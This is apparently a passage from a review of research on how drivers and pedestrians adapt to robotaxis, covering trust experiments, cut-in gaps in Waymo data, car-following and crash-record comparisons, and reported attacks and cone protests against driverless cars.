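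When a model includes such a combination, the effect of timing alone normally describes a person with a score of zero. The lowest possible score here is 1, so the *p*-value of 0.2 doesn't prove that average trust stayed the same. A direct comparison of average trust before and after would help, but Chang and colleagues don't give one. The printed figures for the combined effect also conflict, since a coefficient of −0.31 with a standard error of 0.34 would not be significant.

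Participants filled in the comfort questionnaire only after the crossings. Someone who enjoyed the 20 minutes would probably score high on both comfort and final trust. The combined effect therefore can't show that people's earlier attitudes determined how much trust they gained.

People who reported more careless or less courteous walking habits trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the car always responded safely when these people made a mistake, and that this taught them to rely on it. Pedestrians would probably learn to exploit the cars in the same way. But the result describes overall levels of trust and doesn't show that trust grew faster in careless people, who may have been more trusting from the start.

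A drone recorded everyone's path during the crossings, but the paper reports only trust, so we can't tell from it whether anyone accepted shorter gaps. The researchers also didn't run the same test with human drivers, and twenty minutes of safe crossings might raise people's trust in any kind of traffic.

### Telling novelty from lasting change

A single measurement can't separate a reaction that will fade from one that will last. Mbelekani and Yang describe learning with a formula from psychology, the power law of practice:

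$$P(N) = a + b\,N^{-c}$$

*P* is the behavior after *N* encounters, *a* is the level at which it settles, *b* is roughly how far from that level it starts, and *c* sets how quickly the difference shrinks. If *a* equals the person's behavior around human drivers, the reaction is purely a novelty effect; otherwise, the change is lasting.

In an invented example, two pedestrians each accept a 5-second gap in front of a human driver but want 6 seconds in front of their first robotaxi. One is only wary of something new, so *a* is 5. The other will learn that the car always stops, so *a* is 4. With *c* at ½, their accepted gaps change as follows.

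| Encounters | Novelty wears off | Learns to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 4 | 5.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 25 | 5.2 s | 4.4 s |
| 100 | 5.1 s | 4.2 s |

After four encounters, the pedestrian who is learning to exploit the car behaves exactly as they would around a human driver. A researcher who stopped observing then would conclude that this pedestrian had returned to normal and that the other pedestrian was still adapting.

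The most direct way to find *a* is to measure the same people repeatedly around both robotaxis and human-driven cars. In a simulator study that Mbelekani and Yang describe, pedestrians turned their heads less often before crossing as they gained experience with automated cars that had no display. That result alone could indicate either habituation or learning. Repeated measurement can also distort the results, because people who know they are being watched may cross more carefully, and those who dislike the cars may drop out.

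Researchers can also compare places where robotaxis have operated for years with places where they are new. Because cities differ in other ways, researchers again need to include human drivers in the comparison. For example, pedestrians in an old service area might accept gaps of 4.5 seconds in front of robotaxis and 5.0 in front of human drivers, while those in a new area accept 5.8 and 5.6. Gaps in the old area would then be 1.3 seconds shorter for robotaxis but also 0.6 seconds shorter for human drivers, so experience might explain the remaining 0.7 seconds. Phoenix and Denver would suit this design because Waymo's cars run much the same software in both cities. However, people in Denver may have watched videos of robotaxis stopping for pedestrians long before the service arrived, which would make the effect of experience look smaller than it is.

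A third approach is to measure how many robotaxis each person has encountered. If people's behavior keeps changing as encounters add up, then settles at a level different from how they behave around human drivers, novelty is a poor explanation for the change. Exposure is not random, though, because companies send more cars where demand is high and the streets suit them, and people who are nervous about robotaxis may avoid those streets. An operator could address this by choosing at random which districts receive extra cars.

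### How long existing studies last

Mbelekani and Yang wrote their review for SHAPE-IT, a European research project on how people and automated vehicles interact. They concluded in November 2023 that no truly long-term research existed, by which they meant research covering years of exposure. For driver-assistance systems, they cite a scheme with five phases of adaptation:

- a first encounter, lasting up to six hours
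- learning, for three to four weeks
- trust, from one to six months
- adjustment, from six to 12 months
- readjustment, from one to two years

On this scale, the 20 minutes in Guangzhou and each driver's single pass of the Maryland Cadillac fall within the first phase. The Rochester study lasted about three months, but it did not follow individual drivers. One of the pedestrian studies that Mbelekani and Yang describe was unusually long, with three video sessions seven to nine days apart. Its participants came to trust and rely more on a display that showed the car's status and intentions. Mbelekani and Klaus Bengler also ran a three-month diary study, but its subjects used automated driving themselves.

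The phases may not fit people outside the car. Mbelekani and Yang argue that pedestrians adapt faster than drivers, perhaps within a few encounters, because they only need to know whether the car is predictable and safe. If so, short experiments would capture most of the change. People may learn within a few encounters that a car will stop, but learning to take advantage of this probably takes longer, because they first have to try stepping out or cutting in and see what happens. The drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator learned to get past the automated car over dozens of encounters in one sitting. A pedestrian could take months to have that many close encounters on the street.

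Mbelekani and Yang propose a mixed-reality experiment that would follow the same drivers and pedestrians for four weeks to find out when their behavior stops changing. Under the five-phase scheme, the experiment would end at about the same time as the learning phase.

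## Recorded traffic around robotaxis

Automated cars record the vehicles around them, so their data contain thousands of encounters with drivers who were not taking part in an experiment. Researchers have relied mainly on two public collections. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, released in 2021, contains about 103,000 clips of 20 seconds each from six American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco. The clips show the positions of the Waymo and every road user its sensors detected, ten times a second. Lyft's collection comes from 20 automated test cars that drove fixed routes in Palo Alto, California, between October 2019 and March 2020. Both let researchers compare how people drive near the automated car with how they drive near human-driven cars.

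### Cutting in front of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares how much room drivers leave when they cut in front of a Waymo and in front of a human-driven car. A program searched 25,906 clips in which the Waymo kept moving at 18 km/h (11 mph) or more for at least five seconds. It looked for cars that moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo, or just ahead of a human-driven car within 75 m of it, and found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. The gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance at the moment the cutting-in car crossed into the lane.

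The median cut-in gap was 7.58 m ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 m ahead of a human-driven car. The gap was under 10 m in 68.0% of cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 51.8% of those ahead of human-driven cars.

| Gap | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The difference in medians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a good deal. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time.

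Drivers also cut in front of Waymos at higher speeds (a median of 52 km/h against 38 km/h). To check whether speed explained the shorter gaps, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 m and 9.25 m, so most of the difference remained.

The comparison matched only the speed of the car behind, not how much faster the cutting-in car was going. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of Waymos, the cutting-in car was at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing. The median cutting-in car was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when the car behind was human-driven. At a difference of 6.9 km/h, a gap of 7.6 m grows to 10 m in about 1.3 seconds. Many of these drivers may have overtaken a slower Waymo and moved back in, and a driver who is pulling away can safely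 leave less room ahead of any car.

The larger speed difference means that drivers who cut in were pulling away from Waymos faster than from human-driven cars, because Alhuraish and colleagues subtract the speed of the car behind from that of the cutting-in car. They instead interpret it as a higher closing speed, and as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. The case they replay in detail is one of the few in which the Waymo was catching up. The other driver braked after merging, and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds. Only 61 of the 706 cut-ins had a time to collision, and the median was 10.2 seconds, not significantly different from the 8.3 seconds for human-driven cars. The Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in. Most of these cut-ins were therefore mild, and only crash records could show whether the rest lead to collisions.

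Another reason to doubt that drivers are generally more willing to push in front of Waymos is that gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of them. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps gaps from getting that short. Measurement error could also explain the difference. A Waymo can locate itself and a car directly in front of it better than it can locate two cars 75 m away, one of which may be partly hidden. Errors in locating those two cars would spread out the measured gaps ahead of human-driven cars, putting more of them both under 5 m and over 10 m, as in the table.

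### Doubts about the detector

Alhuraish and colleagues' median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds in both groups, just above the program's minimum of 0.5. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) sorted 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset into two types, which lasted 3.6 and 4.6 seconds on average. The definitions differ, since Alhuraish and colleagues started timing only when the car crossed into the new lane. But moving from the edge of a lane to its center in 0.6 seconds requires a sideways speed of about 3 meters per second, and the average top sideways speeds for Chung and colleagues' two types were 1.0 and 1.4 meters per second.

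The program may therefore have timed only part of each lane change, or counted some events that were not lane changes. A car drifting toward the line, or a small error in its estimated position, could look like a very fast lane change. The reported distances are also inconsistent. The smallest distance between the cars during a lane change can't exceed their distance at entry, yet its median is 12.1 m and the median distance at entry is 7.6 m. At least one of these figures does not measure what Alhuraish and colleagues describe.

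The program also required the front of the cutting-in car to be within 25 m of the car behind, which excludes gaps of more than about 20 m once the car's own length is subtracted. If drivers often move over much farther ahead of Waymos, the comparison misses those cut-ins. At 50 km/h, a car covers the median gap of 7.5 m in 0.54 seconds. On Maryland highways, where Jenness and colleagues counted every cut-in, only about one driver in seven left less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the car marked "self-driving". City streets differ from highways, but the 25 m limit probably explains some of the contrast in gaps.

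### Two explanations for the shorter gaps

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is exploitation, in which drivers pull in front of a Waymo because they know it won't speed up to block them. The other, which they call implicit recalibration, is that drivers have unconsciously come to feel that a car that brakes smoothly and reliably is less risky to pull in front of, a feeling that would be accurate.

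Positions and speeds alone can't show whether a driver who cuts in close to a Waymo is exploiting it or feels safer around it, but the two kinds of cut-in should happen at different times. A driver exploiting the Waymo has a reason to take a short gap when it saves time, such as before an exit or in a queue, while one who feels safer would leave less room even with nothing to gain. Nobody has yet separated the cut-ins this way.

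Drivers may also not have changed their behavior at all. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that a Waymo stays farther behind the car in front than most people do, which leaves gaps that a human driver would have closed. The clips record only the gaps that drivers accepted, not the ones they rejected. A driver with the same standards everywhere could accept different gaps ahead of Waymos because different gaps were available.

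In Chung and colleagues' study of the same traffic, however, human drivers were slightly more likely to change lanes gently ahead of a Waymo than ahead of a human-driven car. A program sorted lane changes into a gentler type and a more abrupt one, using ten features such as duration, angle and acceleration. The gentler type made up 1,047 of 1,706 lane changes ahead of a Waymo (61%) and 3,069 of 5,397 ahead of a human-driven car (57%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the shorter gaps, because the ten features leave out the gap, and a driver can move over gently while leaving little room.

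When human drivers changed lanes, the car behind braked noticeably in 33% of cases if it was a Waymo and in 26% if a human was driving it. So Waymos made room more often, as Millard-Ball's argument assumes. Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver gained from each combination of choices and found that these payoffs rarely matched those in the game of chicken. But the choices in their model are smooth and abrupt driving rather than yielding and going first, so this finding is weak evidence against Millard-Ball's argument.

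### Following an automated car

Studies of drivers behind automated cars have produced conflicting results. Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) used Waymo's recordings, as did *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues), which covers only highways. *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic* (Sun, Huang and He, 2024) used Lyft's collection because it has far more examples. The table compares driving behind an automated car with driving behind a human-driven one.

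| Study | Cases behind automated cars | Distance kept | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 264 | Shorter, measured in time | Longer |
| Huang and colleagues | 229 | Shorter below 42 km/h, longer above 103 km/h | Longer below 15 km/h, shorter above 38 km/h |
| Sun and colleagues | 19,754 | Not compared directly | Shorter |

Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers may be curious about automated cars and think they can manage tailgating one at low speed, but may trust it less at high speed. On highways, drivers left 0.78 m more room to the side when passing a Waymo than when passing a human-driven car. This is consistent with the extra room that drivers gave the marked Cadillac in Maryland, but the 0.78 m estimate comes from only 37 passes of Waymos and 26 of other cars.

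It is even less clear whether drivers hold a steadier speed behind automated cars. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Wen's study as finding more speed variation behind Waymos, while Sun and colleagues cite it as finding less. At high speed, Huang and colleagues report more variation in their abstract but less in their results. Sun and colleagues found that speeds in Lyft's data were clearly steadier at low speed, but slightly less steady among fast drivers who responded little to the car ahead.

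Even a consistent result would not prove that drivers treat automation differently. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested three other reasons why drivers might follow Lyft's cars more closely:

- The recordings captured the two kinds of car in different traffic conditions.
- The automated cars' driving varied less.
- The automated cars had a different driving style.

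All three contributed to the shorter distances. A driver can stay closer to any car that moves steadily, so someone who didn't know Lyft's car was automated might have followed it just as closely.

When a study combines datasets, differences between the sources can also be mistaken for effects of automation. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2023) reports that human drivers follow automated cars at shorter and less variable time gaps. It uses Lyft's recordings and NGSIM, an older collection of ordinary American traffic. The analysis adjusts for differences between the two sources, but all the automated cars are in Lyft's recordings, so it can only partly separate the effect of automation from the effect of the source.

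### Who goes first at a stop sign

Intersections are a better place to look for exploitation than car-following, because a driver who follows a car closely doesn't take anything from it. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) examines about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops, where neither driver has priority by default and the two have to work out who goes first.

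Both companies' cars were cautious when they crossed after a human driver. Waymos reached the point where the paths met an average of 5.3 seconds after the human driver had left it, compared with 4.1 seconds between two human drivers in Waymo's recordings. Lyft's cars took an average of 7.4 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds between two human drivers in Lyft's recordings.

Rahmani and colleagues also calculated, moment by moment, which car would arrive first if both kept their speed. A driver who was on course to arrive second but went first had probably sped up or refused to slow down. They conclude that human drivers did this more often to Lyft's cars than to Waymo's. Game theory predicts the same pattern because Lyft's cars yielded more.

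This evidence is weaker than it looks. It relies partly on looking at graphs, and the statistical test compares encounters that the human driver won with encounters that the automated car won, not with encounters between two humans. In Lyft's crossings, the human won 93 and the automated car won 62. With so few encounters, a difference as large as the reported one would arise by chance about one time in seven. Rahmani and colleagues nevertheless report a *p*-value below 0.001, probably because they counted the many moments within one encounter as separate observations.

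The braking figures don't suggest that people bullied Lyft's cars either. At crossings, the peak braking needed to avoid a collision averaged 0.65 meters per second squared for Lyft cars that went second and 0.61 for human drivers in the same position. Where paths merged, Lyft cars needed slightly less braking than human drivers. Waymos needed less than human drivers in both situations, which could mean that people pushed them less or that the Waymos slowed down earlier.

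### How far to trust the Waymo clips

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) doubt that the dataset suits research on driving behavior, partly because of its age. Later releases added maps and sensor data to the original clips but no new driving, so all the clips predate 2021. At the time, Waymo's cars still had a person in the driver's seat in most of the six cities, and few local drivers had encountered them often. The cut-in study, which appeared in 2026, therefore describes how people drove around Waymo's cars in about 2020.

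Waymo's software estimated each position in the clips from what the sensors recorded before and after that moment. This smooths the tracks, which removes noise but can also remove sudden braking, hesitation at a green light and small corrections during a lane change. 71.7% of the traffic-signal states are missing or unknown, so researchers often can't tell whether a car was slowing for a red light or for another car.

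Zhang and colleagues tested the clips against footage of driverless robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The clips contain too few short headways (the time between one car and the next passing the same point) and too few hard brakings. When a light turned green, robotaxis in Phoenix crossed about 2 seconds after the car ahead, sooner than any Waymo in the clips. That result comes from only seven robotaxis, but human drivers in the clips also seem slow. The second car in a queue crossed 2.9 seconds after the first, on average, against 2.3 seconds in a 2005 study that used traffic cameras. Some of this difference could be because drivers now start more slowly than they did 20 years ago.

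The comparison also covered 38 times a robotaxi braked to a stop behind another car, and 13 robotaxi lane changes. In both cases, the Phoenix driving differed more from the clips than the clips differed from one another. The reported statistical significance is probably too strong, because Zhang and colleagues compared each Phoenix event with every clip and treated the thousands of pairs as independent, even though they reused the same 38 stops and 13 lane changes.

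Nearly all these tests concern how Waymos drive, not how people respond to them. Only ten human drivers in the Phoenix footage followed a robotaxi away from a green light, and their timing did not differ significantly from the clips. Zhang and colleagues also say they can't separate the effects of newer software, a different city and smoothing. Their critique therefore casts more doubt on whether the cut-in results apply to today's cars than on whether drivers left shorter gaps in the first place. For this reason, Chung and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the critique, present their own lane-change study as a demonstration of a method.

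### What it would take to see change

All these studies compare automated cars with human-driven ones within one period, so they can't show whether the difference in gaps is growing or fading. The clips don't identify other drivers, so nobody can tell how many times a driver has encountered a Waymo before.

Chung and colleagues simulated changes in driving behavior among 400 vehicles that met repeatedly and tended to copy neighbors of the same kind with higher payoffs. Gentle driving became more common whatever the share of automated cars. But the payoffs were fixed and came from the old clips, so the simulated drivers could copy each other but couldn't discover new ways to take advantage of a robotaxi.

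To measure change, researchers would need to record the same streets at regular intervals, starting before robotaxis arrive, and include human-driven cars each time. They could repeat flights along Zhang and colleagues' helicopter route in Phoenix, or use fixed cameras in a city where service is about to open. The recordings would have to show the gaps that drivers chose not to enter, the speeds of both cars and the space the robotaxi left ahead of itself. Researchers would also need to measure how long each kind of car was on the road to calculate cut-in rates. The 706 and 3,172 cut-ins are not rates, because each clip has one Waymo and any number of human-driven cars.

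Software updates complicate the comparison because drivers may respond differently to a more assertive robotaxi even if they have learned nothing. A company could address this by publishing the date of each update or temporarily keeping a few cars on an old version.

Researchers would need roughly 600 cut-ins of each kind in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the whole difference that Alhuraish and colleagues found. At its current mileage, Waymo's fleet probably records that many in less than a day.

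## Crash records

If people do leave less room around robotaxis, this matters for safety mainly when it leads to collisions. Crash records cover every mile a fleet drives and are more recent than the public traffic recordings. But serious crashes are rare, so people could change their behavior for years before anyone could detect it in the crash counts.

### How companies and drivers report crashes

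Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that run automated cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. A light bump to a Waymo at a red light therefore entered the federal data, while the same bump between two private cars usually left no record.

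Raw counts also rise as a fleet drives more, and several companies may report the same crash. Tows can be a misleading measure of severity, because operators collect any car that can't continue driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did.

Crash comparisons can also mislead when they mix units. According to Waymo's safety page, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average driver would look more than 70% worse if compared with the 1.9 figure.

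### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the two kinds of record comparable. They took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. After reading the companies' descriptions, they dropped 239 that happened off public roads, involved a human driving or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also dropped two that had no usable description, leaving 736.

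Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of these crashes to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, or 22% of the total.

The federal data record police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues infer that their count of 159 is, if anything, too high. But 16% of the 577 crashes they left out is about 90, which brings the total with police involvement to roughly 180. The judgment calls probably have little effect on the total, but they may change which crashes it includes.

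The comparison with human drivers covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco.

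| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Waymo hit a car from behind | 2 | 22 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another car hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 22 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 59 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 39 | −77% | −88% to −55% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
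| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The two rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. The estimates for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

### The crashes that remain

In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one hits the other, so the expected number of crashes is 22 for each role. Waymo's software controls how closely the car follows and how fast it reacts, and it avoided about 20 of the 22 crashes in which it would have hit someone. It has much less control over the driver behind, and in 13 of the 15 actual two-vehicle rear-end crashes, someone else drove into the Waymo.

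The remaining rear-end crashes therefore depend mostly on other people, so they are a good place to look for adaptation. Drivers who learn that Waymos wait for pedestrians may leave more room, while drivers who trust the cars' smooth braking may follow more closely. The robotaxi's behavior still matters, because a car that brakes suddenly or hesitates is easier to hit. The 40% reduction is also uncertain because it is based on 13 crashes.

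Jang studied rear-end crashes without using mileage, which let him include every company. His method treats the cars that get hit as a rough sample of the cars on the road, and compares how often a group of drivers hits others with how often others hit them. The ratio is 1 for human drivers. For driverless cars, it was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Teoh and colleagues' counts for Waymo give a similar ratio of 2/13, or 0.15.

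The method fails if automated cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly. Jang sees no sign of this, since 52% of the automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so these percentages don't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This suggests that many of the other drivers were squeezing past a stopped robotaxi, much as drivers in Rochester went around the slow shuttle.

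The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the reported points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other car, but when Jang had a language model read the descriptions, it identified the automated car as the one that did the hitting in only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions to decide which car hit the other, so their count of two may be low. Jang's ratio uses the points of contact instead, which makes it a useful check.

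### Are automated cars rear-ended more often?

According to Jang, a 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues found that in most crashes in California's early reports on automated cars, another driver rear-ended the automated car, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. This finding is the source of a common belief that other drivers rear-end automated cars unusually often.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo still had fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers did. They made up a larger share of its crashes because it had so few crashes of other kinds.

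California required reports of crashes with any amount of damage, so the records include many bumps that human drivers would not report. Of the 262 front-to-rear crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample, only a fifth were serious enough that someone might have called the police. The early cars also had test drivers and much older software, so their record is a poor guide to how people treat today's robotaxis.

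### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It lists 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction of any crash type, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, or 48% fewer. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The page doesn't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit someone from those in which someone hit the Waymo.

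Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues report 81%, but their human benchmarks differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo didn't operate at the time. The reduction in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by Teoh and colleagues' method.

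Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, the Waymo was empty. If empty trips become more common, as they recently have in California, injuries per mile could fall even if everyone drove as before. Counting airbag deployments avoids most of this problem, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark.

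Comparing earlier versions of the page may show change over time. The oldest Waymo version used here covers 127 million miles through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo published another version after December. Subtracting each version's figures from the next version's gives the following results for front-to-rear injury crashes.

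| Period | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Actual | Actual per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through September 2025 | 127.2 | 76 | 44 | 0.35 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.5 | 26 | 13 | 0.30 |
| January to June 2026 | 100.6 | 67 | 31 | 0.31 |

The rate has not visibly risen as more people have got used to the cars. But there were only 44 crashes before October 2025 and 44 after it, so the true rate could have changed by anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about a third. The mix of cities also changed, because Atlanta appears only in the latest version, and software updates could have hidden a change in other drivers' behavior. Pedestrian injury crashes rose from four to seven over the same period, while the number expected at human drivers' rate rose from 51 to 93, so if pedestrians are stepping out more boldly, the cars are nearly always stopping in time.

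### How many crashes it would take to see adaptation

Suppose a researcher compares two periods of equal mileage, and the rate of some crash type in the second is *r* times the rate in the first. If the first period has *n* crashes, the second should have about *rn*. Random variation in a crash count has a variance about equal to the count itself, so the variance of the difference between the two periods is (1 + *r*)*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference, (*r* − 1)*n*, must be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives

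$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(1+r)}{(r-1)^2}$$

For a 20% rise, *r* is 1.2 and *n* is about 430. Teoh and colleagues counted 159 police-reportable crashes across all crash types and companies, but only 13 in which another driver rear-ended a driverless Waymo in a two-vehicle crash. If those 13 were the first-period count, the rate would have to rise to nearly two and a half times its former level for a researcher to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

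Waymo has a front-to-rear injury crash about once every 3 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, collecting 430 of them for the first period alone would take more than six years. A growing fleet would need less time, but comparing cities or software versions would take more. By contrast, the fleet probably records enough cut-ins in a day to detect a change in gaps.

Deaths are even rarer. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either, while American drivers average one death per 80 million miles. At that average rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.6 deaths, so two crashes don't show a difference. The calculation also counts crashed vehicles for Waymo but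 deaths for the country, the kind of mismatch that Waymo warns about. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles. He also thinks companies should restart the count after major software updates, which would make a slow change in other people's behavior even harder to detect.

Minor crashes are common enough to avoid this problem. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year from operators of automated cars, but it has changed what they must report. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, a company need not report a crash with $1,000 of damage or less unless its car hit something, its car was the only vehicle involved, or the crash met one of the criteria for serious crashes, such as an injury that needed hospital treatment. NHTSA says in *Agency Information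 Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car.

Minor rear-end crashes are the most likely to show a change in how people drive around robotaxis. A researcher who compared 2024 with 2026 could find fewer of them even if drivers had become more careless. Comparing only periods after June 2025 would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude the years when robotaxis were new in most cities.

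### What crash records leave out

Crash records do not include cases where road users successfully exploit a robotaxi, such as when a pedestrian steps out and the robotaxi stops. NHTSA rejected a proposal to make companies report near misses because of the extra work, and it also declined to require mileage figures.

Crash records also leave out delays, because a stopped car that nobody hits is not a crash, however long people wait behind it. Zipper describes a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco during which many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections.

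A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without being hit. If a Waymo brakes for a pedestrian who steps out to test it, the car behind may stop in time but be hit by the next car. Under NHTSA's definition, the Waymo is involved if its braking contributed to the collision, or if someone alleges that it did. But Waymo can report the crash only if it learns of it, and the drivers may not mention the robotaxi to anyone. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its crash-rate comparison because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes some of the crashes that adaptation could cause.

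Crash records also usually omit why the other person acted as they did. A driver who rear-ends a Waymo may have been testing it, filming it or looking at a phone. Some crashes begin inside the robotaxi, as when a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path.

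## Case reports of blocked, vandalized and burned robotaxis

News articles, police statements and riders' accounts sometimes include the reason someone got in a robotaxi's way, because a reporter or an officer asked. But an incident becomes public only if someone films it, calls the police or talks to the press.

### Chandler, Arizona, 2017 to 2018

In 2017, Waymo began testing vans in Chandler, near Phoenix, with an employee in the driver's seat who could take over. By the start of 2019, people had attacked the vans at least 21 times, according to a police detective quoted in KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019).

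*Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda, describes several attacks on self-driving vans. One man slashed a van's tire as it waited at an intersection, and others threw rocks. Another man waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. He told police that he despised driverless cars and mentioned the woman whom a self-driving Uber test car had killed in nearby Tempe in March 2018. Police warned another resident after several reports that he had tried to run vans off the road with his Jeep, once by driving head-on at one until it stopped. His wife said he found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans, but the couple also said the trouble began when one nearly hit their 10-year-old son.

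One evening a drunk man stood in the street in front of a Waymo van because he was tired of seeing the vans in his neighborhood. The employee on board told police that Waymo preferred to stop sending vehicles to the area. The man got a warning, and Waymo apparently stopped sending vans there.

In another police report, an officer wrote that test drivers were switching to manual control because they worried about what hostile drivers might do. This was sensible, but it meant the software was not driving in some of the encounters that would have tested it hardest.

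### The Week of Cone, July 2023

Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against the dominance of cars, protested by putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, which then stayed stopped until someone removed the cone. The group held this campaign, which it called the Week of Cone, in early July 2023 because California's Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on July 13 on letting Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services in the city. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the group's complaints that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare".

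A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on the night of July 8, when they stopped three cars. On their busiest night that week they made about 10 stops, sometimes stopping the same car more than once. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), the two companies had about 400 cars on the streets at night that summer, so the protesters stopped less than 3% of them even on their busiest night. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet.

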